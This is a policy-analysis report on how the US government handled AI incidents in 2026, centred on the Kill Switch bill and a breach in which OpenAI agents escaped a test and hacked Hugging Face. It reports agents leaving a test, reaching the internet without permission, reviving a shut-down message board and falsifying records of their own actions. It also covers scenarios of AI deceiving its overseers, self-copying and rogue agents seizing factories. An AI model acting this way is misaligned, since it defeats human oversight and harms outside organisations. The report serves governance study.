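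The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. Companies would also have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, determined that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

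The company would have to confirm as soon as practicable that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on every order.

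This would be a security measure in the sense used here, because the secretary would not have to declare an emergency or show a foreign connection. If an American company's agent started altering bank payments on a Friday afternoon, as in the earlier example, the secretary could order the company to switch it off that evening, which no existing statute clearly allows. The law would apply only if both the company and its system were large enough.

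The bill might not have covered the breach that made it famous.

| Condition in the bill | The July breach |
|---|---|
| The system took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Likely, but OpenAI has not published the cost |
| The company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Doubtful for an internal model with no customers |
| One of four triggers: | |
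| – at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No deaths, and no known losses on that scale |
| – interference with a lawful instruction to shut down | Possible, because agents revived a message board that staff had shut down |
| – concealment from a monitoring system | Yes, because some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions |
| – pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend | Yes |
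| The incident happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Disputed |

The last condition causes the most trouble. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the exemption applied. Congress could settle this by stating that the exemption ends when a system reaches anything outside the test.

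Another trigger is so broad that companies would have to report any case of a large model pursuing an unintended goal outside a test, even if it harmed nobody. A coding assistant that cheated on a task might qualify. CISA could receive far more reports than its reduced staff could read. Reports could also come late, because the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. In July, that took OpenAI a week.

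In an interview on 6 August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu was hoping to pass it before the current Congress ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, since Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post there. A president who opposes new AI rules could still veto it.

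Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal AI rules should override state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws, but the bill itself had not appeared by the end of the month.

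### The states sue and the president declines to regulate

State officials responded more forcefully than federal ones. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August to demand more details. Alabama's attorney general said on 24 August that the state had opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). He also sent OpenAI a subpoena.

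California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state's case will be stronger if it can show that managers ignored warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

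Some federal officials wanted the breach handled through ordinary regulation, such as subpoenas and lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI companies liable for what they build. Former President Obama replied, "That's not how we treat airlines or drug companies" (Johnson 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Liability can make a company more careful next time, but OpenAI's agents finished their attack in three days, and a court may need years to reach a judgment.

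On 21 September Trump defended light regulation in a post on Truth Social. He dismissed the worry that AI will kill people, compared it to environmentalists' warnings about the climate, and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", without saying when that would be.

Eight days later Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

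- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release;
- a separate internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

A further clause, that companies should ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

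The accord fits the July breach better than the August framework does, because it covers training and asks for checks by people outside the team running a test. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the safety failures. The accord does not rule out later laws. Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

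Trump also signed an executive order that day. It replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave no agency new power over AI companies.

### Reactions abroad

American officials were worried about foreign reactions even before the Kill Switch bill was introduced. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, recounts a 22 July Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch". Such talk had followed the restrictions on foreign access to some American models. The next day, two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch bill. Lieu wanted a way to stop a dangerous system, but a foreign customer might see the bill as another way for Washington to cut off a service.

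Neither the British government nor the European Commission appears to have taken formal action over the breach. It is unclear whether the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act would apply to an unreleased model in an American company's internal test.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

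The two governments were using the two accounts that Sears described. The essay in the party journal presented AI as a possible danger to everyone, while Trump's September post treated losing to a rival as the main danger. However, the essay was not a government measure, and warnings about American models may also suit Beijing in its rivalry with Washington.

### Why nobody declared an emergency

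No federal official appears to have publicly explained why the government did not treat the breach as a national emergency, so the evidence for any explanation is mostly circumstantial.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and here an American company's agents had attacked a company headquartered in New York. Trump could have declared an emergency and invoked another statute, but none clearly let him order OpenAI to change how it tests models. If investigators had traced the same attack to a Chinese laboratory, he could have used the cyber emergency in force since 2015 without declaring a new one.

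The lack of a foreign attacker does not explain why the government took no lesser measure. In June the Commerce Department sent an American company a letter restricting foreigners' access to its models, and it could have tried the same with OpenAI. But a letter like that would have done little about the problem in July, which was that agents had escaped from a test inside the company. Officials might have used one to punish or pressure OpenAI, though the company was already asking for their approval.

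The limited damage probably mattered too. The breach killed nobody and interrupted no essential service, and it had ended eight days before OpenAI disclosed it, so an emergency order could not have stopped it. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, still called it the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). But the government responded to the Morris Worm by prosecuting its author and funding a response team at a university, so the comparison does not imply an emergency.

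Officials acted against Anthropic in June even though there were no victims, so damage cannot explain the contrast with July. The breach might have mattered more if the agents had broken into a government network. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thinks such an incident could begin with authorised security testing.

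OpenAI also cooperated once it knew about the breach. The Record reported that it investigated jointly with Hugging Face and gave the company access to its models without the usual safety filters so that it could analyse attacks. OpenAI also let METR's researchers read more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI and wrote that he saw "no malicious intent", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he made his demands directly to OpenAI, including one for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. With the victim satisfied and OpenAI changing its practices, officials had less reason to compel anyone. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had refused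 to withdraw its model, and the letter came within hours.

This explanation fits July better than the autumn. By the end of August the public knew that OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks, and on 29 September the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the hacking began. California sued after these disclosures. The federal government signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI on the day the story appeared.

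Fear of losing ground to China has the best direct evidence, because Trump gave it as his reason for not restricting the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But both men were defending a general policy two months after the breach, not explaining a decision made in July. Rivalry with China can also be a reason to act. Commerce justified the June controls by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models. Worry about China therefore seems to favour measures that keep American technology from foreigners but to discourage measures that would slow American companies, such as a shutdown order to OpenAI.

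The government also had no published plan for an AI accident. CISA's playbooks covered malicious attacks, and the June directives put nobody in charge after an incident. With a plan, officials might have graded the incident, named a lead agency and held a public review, but it is less clear that they would have issued a binding order. They had no plan for the Anthropic bypass either, but they found a power to use within a day. After the breach, they had weeks to look for one and chose to negotiate in private.

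## Crisis exercises, surveys and experiments

There were only two cases in June and July 2026, and officials have not fully explained either. Researchers have tried to learn more by watching what people do in simulated crises, or by asking them what they expect and would support. These methods are cheap and can cover disasters that have not happened. But nobody in an exercise loses a job or an election over a bad decision, so the results are better evidence of what people find difficult than of what they would decide in a real crisis.

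### A crisis on paper

The simplest exercises have no players. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, considers how the federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical threats. In one, an AI system escapes its developer's control. In another, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users get past a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

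The loss-of-control scenario is the most detailed. A company uses its newest model to automate much of its AI research, which then runs about ten times faster. Tests suggest the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to copy itself to another data centre. The company keeps using the model because it fears a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the risk but pay more attention to China and to people who misuse AI.

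In this scenario, the government runs into trouble long before it has to choose a legal power, and many of the recommendations are meant to help it find out about problems sooner. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies, staff a hotline with people able to recognise an AI emergency, and place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. Agencies would also write response plans with agreed triggers and test them in drills.

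Some of this has since happened in a weaker form. The National Security Agency now has a key role in a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). California requires large developers to report critical incidents, and the September accord asks companies to use outside auditors. None of these measures gives government inspectors the right to be on site. An inspector at OpenAI might have seen the warning signs that preceded the July breach.

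A study like this can show that phone numbers or plans are missing, but not whether officials would use them if they existed. Wasil and his colleagues chose both the scenarios and the gaps. They presented the scenarios as plausible, not certain, and relied on contested assumptions, such as that AI could greatly speed up its own development.

### The attack on Los Angeles

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that began in spring 2025 and used the same scenario.

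Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND and other institutions. All 11 players in the last game had worked in government, compared with only one of the 12 in the third game. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each game lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

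The players first learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' imaginary staffs offered options including military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems.

In all four games, the players argued about who had done it, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

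| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

A government can't easily send forces to the Taiwan Strait against China while asking China for help with a runaway program. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also worried about further attacks, and the less they knew about what might come next, the more they favoured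 aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

They had trouble turning this into orders. They wanted to switch off the riskiest systems but did not know which those were, and they doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown. When deciding which infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

In the second half, a week had passed and investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Every group now wanted to attack them, and proposals ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted to work with China and wished that the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand. Players in one game pointed out that the agents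 had probably compromised the communications needed to attack them or to work with China. In two games, players disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

Smith and colleagues do not report that any group debated whether to declare a national emergency, which is not very surprising because the game begins with 26 people dead and the president's most senior advisers already assembled. Researchers can use the game to study what such a group does, but not what brings an event to its attention. RAND's account also gives the number of games in which a point came up, not the number of players who supported it. Rich Girven, who worked on a later RAND study, writes that the goal of the games is "not prediction but preparedness".

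Wargames about ordinary cyberattacks have produced similar hesitation. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson describe games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which American policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack. They concluded that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Every debate centred on whether the country was at war. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack (study text reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025).

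Responsibility for the attack was most uncertain in the Russia game. One private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view. Some players were still willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating because the attack was so severe.

The two sets of games suggest that doubt about who attacked limits retaliation more than protective measures at home. RAND's players were ready to isolate data centres before they knew whom to blame. In a real crisis, their lawyers would have needed a statute that allowed this. Because IEEPA covers only foreign threats, they would have had a reason to favour the theory that China was responsible, which was also the theory most likely to start a war.

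### Deciding that it is a crisis

RAND's European games bear more directly on what makes officials escalate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one game each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

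The players knew that criminals were responsible, but they could not agree on whether the attacks were a national crisis or a problem that the police and cyber agencies could handle. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not independently test the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would have damaged a strategic asset and required the government to admit that it had backed the wrong company.

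The game then introduced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download for free. The players lost most of their influence, because they could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company. A legal power to shut down a developer's service would have had the same weakness.

Afterwards, participants wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance, which would probably have saved time in the exercise. But American officials imposed the June controls without any published threshold, and the Treasury has never used the precise threshold in terrorism insurance law. Officials can use a threshold to decide when to act, but they still need a usable power and a reason to use it.

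*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games played by 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, a virus that someone had designed with AI escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players weighed whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people trying to misuse them, and at what point security measures would hold back science and business. Although the crisis involved a virus designed with AI, they gave the highest priority to a public health measure, better surveillance for new diseases.

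The exercise in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began with something more like the July breach. Players in the roles of US agencies received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then a report that China might have developed AGI. Designers probably add such twists to make a game more demanding, but they also make a domestic accident look like a familiar contest between states. A game without foreign involvement would better test how officials treat an accident at an American company.

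### Rehearsals at the AI companies

AI companies are also planning for this kind of disaster. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be a group of agents that escapes from an internal test or a person who finds a harmful use for a model already on sale.

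The planners concentrate on the political reaction. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but would run into obstacles. Many members of Congress do not understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on data centre spending, and people can already download capable models that no company can recall. Much of the work is educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the bills that politicians would turn to afterwards.

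OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published results, so outsiders don't know what choices the players had, whether anyone played a government official, or what happened when the cause was unclear.

The choice of subject still shows that these companies are preparing for the kind of policy window Kingdon described. However, they seem to expect the decisive response to come from Congress, which played no part in imposing the June controls. A company that has rehearsed only for legislation could be badly prepared for a letter from the Commerce Department.

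Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. They know the technology well, but they also talk to one another every day, so their shared expectation is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

### What officials expect

IST also ran the largest recent survey of national security officials on these questions. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and the others included academic and technical experts. The median respondent had ten years of government experience. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports that nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

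| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four respondents said 10% or more |
| Catastrophe risk compared with the level they find acceptable | At or above it for 61% of those who answered both questions |
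| Whether operators could detect an AI agent that exceeds its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% said it is difficult or impossible |
| Main weaknesses in defending against AI threats | Speed of response 59%; legal and regulatory frameworks 48%; coordination with companies 38% |

The headline figure of 33 per cent is hard to interpret because respondents may have had different events in mind. OpenAI's agents were arguably operating outside human control for three days in July, and a respondent thinking of that kind of event could reasonably give a very high probability. Someone who imagined a permanent loss of control would give a lower one. These differences may explain some of the huge spread in the answers. They may also explain why so many respondents thought a loss of control was fairly likely while only a quarter gave a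 catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

The sample probably over-represents people who worry about AI. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people with strong views are more likely to complete a survey of over 70 questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, supported the survey. The respondents may still be right, but their answers cannot be taken to represent the views of the average official at the Treasury or the FBI. The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the July breach, so respondents' views may have changed since.

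Respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. Within days, the July breach gave this view some support. It also showed that officials can worry about a danger and still not issue an order when it arrives. Giving a probability in a confidential survey does not commit respondents to act, and many of them have left government and could not issue an order.

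In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that almost all of the foreign policy experts surveyed thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. This does not settle whether governments should use emergency powers to catch up.

### What the public would accept

One poll did ask Americans about emergency powers. On 25 February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, 35 per cent supported it and 20 per cent were unsure.

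Democrats opposed the idea by 57 per cent to 28, while Republicans supported it by 54 to 29. The parties had held nearly opposite positions in the autumn, when leading Democrats wanted to pause advanced AI and President Trump defended light regulation. In February, however, the government wanted Anthropic to remove limits on military use of its models. Respondents were probably thinking more about that dispute, or about whether they trusted Trump, than about emergency powers in general. An order to shut down a dangerous model might divide the parties differently. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, which is another reason to doubt that their answers will last.

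Later polls found worry about AI in general. In October 2026, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. People had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A president could read these results as permission to regulate, but they are weak evidence that the public would accept shutting down a service that millions use at work.

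All of these polls measured opinion in a period without a catastrophe. The companies' planners expect opinion to change sharply after one, and a poll taken beforehand cannot test that.

### Experiments on reactions to an attack

Experiments come closer to testing it. Researchers randomly assign participants different versions of a news story, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the average answers can be attributed to the differences between the versions.

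In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had comparable effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one, even when they thought the attacks were about equally serious. If officials share this reluctance, it may help explain why cyberattacks have often led to sanctions or repairs but rarely to military action.

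People seem less reluctant to support military retaliation for a cyberattack when it kills someone. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and colleagues showed television news reports of major attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger explained the effect better than fear did.

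Uncertainty matters to the public too. In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied the means and scale of an attack, how certain the government was about who did it, and how long it took to find out. Covertness affected support for retaliation more than any other factor. They found no evidence that scale mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the result on deaths. The two studies used different scenarios, and people may care much more about whether anyone died than about how large the damage was.

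An AI accident may involve no enemy to retaliate against, so an experiment about domestic policy is more relevant. In *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes Toward Cybersecurity Policies* (2021), Keren Snider, Shandler and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,022 Israelis, using simulated news reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Participants who saw reports of an attack became more supportive of strict cybersecurity rules because they felt more threatened. Those who saw reports of a deadly attack particularly wanted the government to be required to warn citizens, while those who saw reports of a nonlethal one were more inclined to support government oversight.

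If AI accidents have the same effect, even one without victims could increase support for regulation. But supporting regulation is very different from supporting a declared emergency. Israelis also live with frequent security threats, so they may react differently from people elsewhere.

None of these four experiments used an AI accident. A direct test would describe one failure, such as the loss of bank payments for a weekend, and vary only whether the cause was foreign hackers, an American company's AI agent, or an ordinary software fault. Participants could say whether the president should declare an emergency, order the company to switch off its system, or leave the matter to regulators. Researchers could also vary how sure investigators were about the cause, since that mattered so much to RAND's players.

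It would be better to run the test on officials, because ordinary citizens do not sign emergency orders. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* shows that researchers can randomise a crisis game for experienced players. In early 2023, CSIS ran one with people who had at least ten years of national security experience, varying what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. Finding enough such players is difficult. Fifty people, the number in RAND's robot games, would be a small sample even if each answered alone, and when players have to agree on advice to the president, four games produce only four decisions.

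## Comparing the cases: which signs went with escalation

Real escalations are almost as rare as crisis games, but the officials involved faced real consequences. The table below codes twelve cases described earlier for eight conditions that might have made officials more likely to escalate. Security monitoring often happens out of public view, so a case counts as escalated here only if officials imposed a binding security measure or declared an emergency. Only the first eight cases meet that test.

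"Part" marks a condition that was partly present or is disputed. A question mark means the evidence is too thin to code, and a dash means relations with a company were not at stake.

| Case | Foreign state blamed or feared | Essential services disrupted | Harm the public could see | Warning from someone with access | Legal power ready | Proposal ready | Hostile relations with the company | Fear of a rival's progress | Handling |
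|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2014 | Yes | No | Part | ? | Yes | ? | – | No | Security measure, later a declared emergency |
| Telecoms supply chains, 2019 | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Part | Declared emergency |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | – | No | Security measure, later a declared emergency |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Regional emergency, then a security measure |
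| Costa Rica, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | – | No | Declared emergency |
| Outbound investment, 2023 | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | – | Yes | Declared emergency |
| St. Paul, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | – | No | Declared emergency (city) |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Security measure |
| Estonia, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | – | No | Technical defence |
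| US personnel records, 2015 | Part | No | Part | ? | Yes | ? | – | No | Repairs and diplomacy |
| Albania, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | – | No | Diplomatic break |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | Loose monitoring, then a voluntary accord |

### Reading the table

Twelve cases are too few for statistics, but they allow two simpler comparisons, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. One is to look for a condition that every escalated case shares, and the other is to find two cases that differ in a single condition and check whether their outcomes differ too. Qualitative comparative analysis is a related modern method for finding combinations of conditions. *Time as a Policy Mechanism and Intelligible Principle* (Tull, 2023) applied it to American national emergencies and also analysed how long they lasted.

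A ready legal power is the only sign that appears in all eight escalated cases, and only if the disputed power in the Anthropic case counts. This is unsurprising, since officials need a law to cite when they issue an order. But they don't always use the powers they have. Obama had a new cyber emergency in force when officials discovered the theft of the personnel files, and he did not use it.

In every escalated case, officials either tied the danger to a foreign state or faced a disruption of essential services. This matches what the laws allow, since presidents need a foreign threat to use IEEPA, while governors, mayors and transport regulators mostly act to keep services running. The July breach is the only case with a plain "No" for both conditions. Estonia and Albania had a "Yes" for both and did not escalate, so even the two together were not enough to cause escalation.

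This pattern deserves some suspicion because it emerged only after the cases were coded. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them, so some rule will nearly always fit. For example, a rule that used visible harm instead of disrupted services would fit equally well, because the public could see the harm in every case where services failed.

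In cases outside the table too, the amount of damage is a poor guide to how governments respond. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, notes that the WannaCry and NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage worldwide and could have led to much harsher European penalties than asset freezes. Paulus (2023) argues in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* that a state's choice of response depends primarily on whether it knows who was responsible.

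The Sony and personnel-records cases suggest that identifying the likely culprit is not always enough for a government to escalate. The two intrusions became public within seven months of each other, under the same president, and American officials had a good idea who was behind each. They formally accused North Korea of the Sony attack and imposed sanctions, but never formally accused China of taking the personnel records. The cases also differed in other ways: only the second was ordinary espionage, and China could retaliate far more painfully than North Korea.

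### June and July 2026

The two AI cases make a better comparison because they happened under the same president, commerce secretary and export law, and neither interrupted an essential service. In June, officials issued a binding order within a day of Amazon's warning, although nobody had reported any damage. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but no federal order followed. So damage did not determine which event led to an order.

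Comparing the two cases rules out damage as the deciding factor, but it can't identify what was, because the cases also differ in five other ways. Five conditions were present in June and missing or weaker in July: a feared foreign user, a well-placed warning, a power that fitted at least part of the problem, a plan inside the government, and a company that officials already distrusted.

The warning reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly by luck. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's Andy Jassy was already due to speak to White House officials about something else on 11 June. When he mentioned the bypass, they sent him to Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but officials restricted only Anthropic's.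 The warning may therefore explain when they acted, but it doesn't explain why they restricted only one company.

Anthropic's recent dealings with the government may help explain the escalation. According to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the telecoms company's access when asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

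If that is right, Jassy's call triggered a plan that already existed. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* gives a reason for caution, noting that the account relied on anonymous sources and that the newspaper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. Amazon looks less responsible for what happened if officials were already preparing to act.

The table has no column for one possible cause of escalation, a company's refusal of a government request. Anthropic declined when officials asked it to withdraw its model, but there is no public sign that OpenAI refused a similar request. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Hostile relations and a refusal can be hard to separate, because each makes the other more likely.

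Rivalry with China was present in both months but affected the choices differently. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence in July. Hugging Face had found that the safeguards on leading American models hindered its investigation. Tighter controls on American models could have led the next victim to rely more on Chinese ones.

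OpenAI's later release of Astra offers a rough check. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Astra was out by September and was the company's first model to reach its own highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. No export letter appears to have followed. OpenAI's better relations with officials could explain this, but so could the voluntary review process the White House had set up by then.

### What was visible in advance

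In early June, an outsider could have seen that Anthropic was vulnerable, but had little chance of guessing when the order would come. The feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the rivalry with China and the existence of "is informed" letters were already public. The NSA's reported lobbying and Jassy's call became public only after the order. Outsiders also usually learn late who was behind a cyberattack, as they did after the Sony hack, though they can see disrupted services within hours.

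The administration's stated policy wrongly suggested that escalation was unlikely. Just Security reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of a Biden-era export rule on AI, saying it would have stifled innovation. The executive order of 2 June 2026 praised the removal of constraints on AI developers.

A better sign of escalation is that the same order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, as a letter from Senator Budd's office points out. The letter also mentions reports that officials had told the civilian testing centre to stop publishing its findings. Security agencies were taking over work that had been done more openly. But the arrangement was still in place in July, so its presence alone doesn't distinguish months with an order from months without one.

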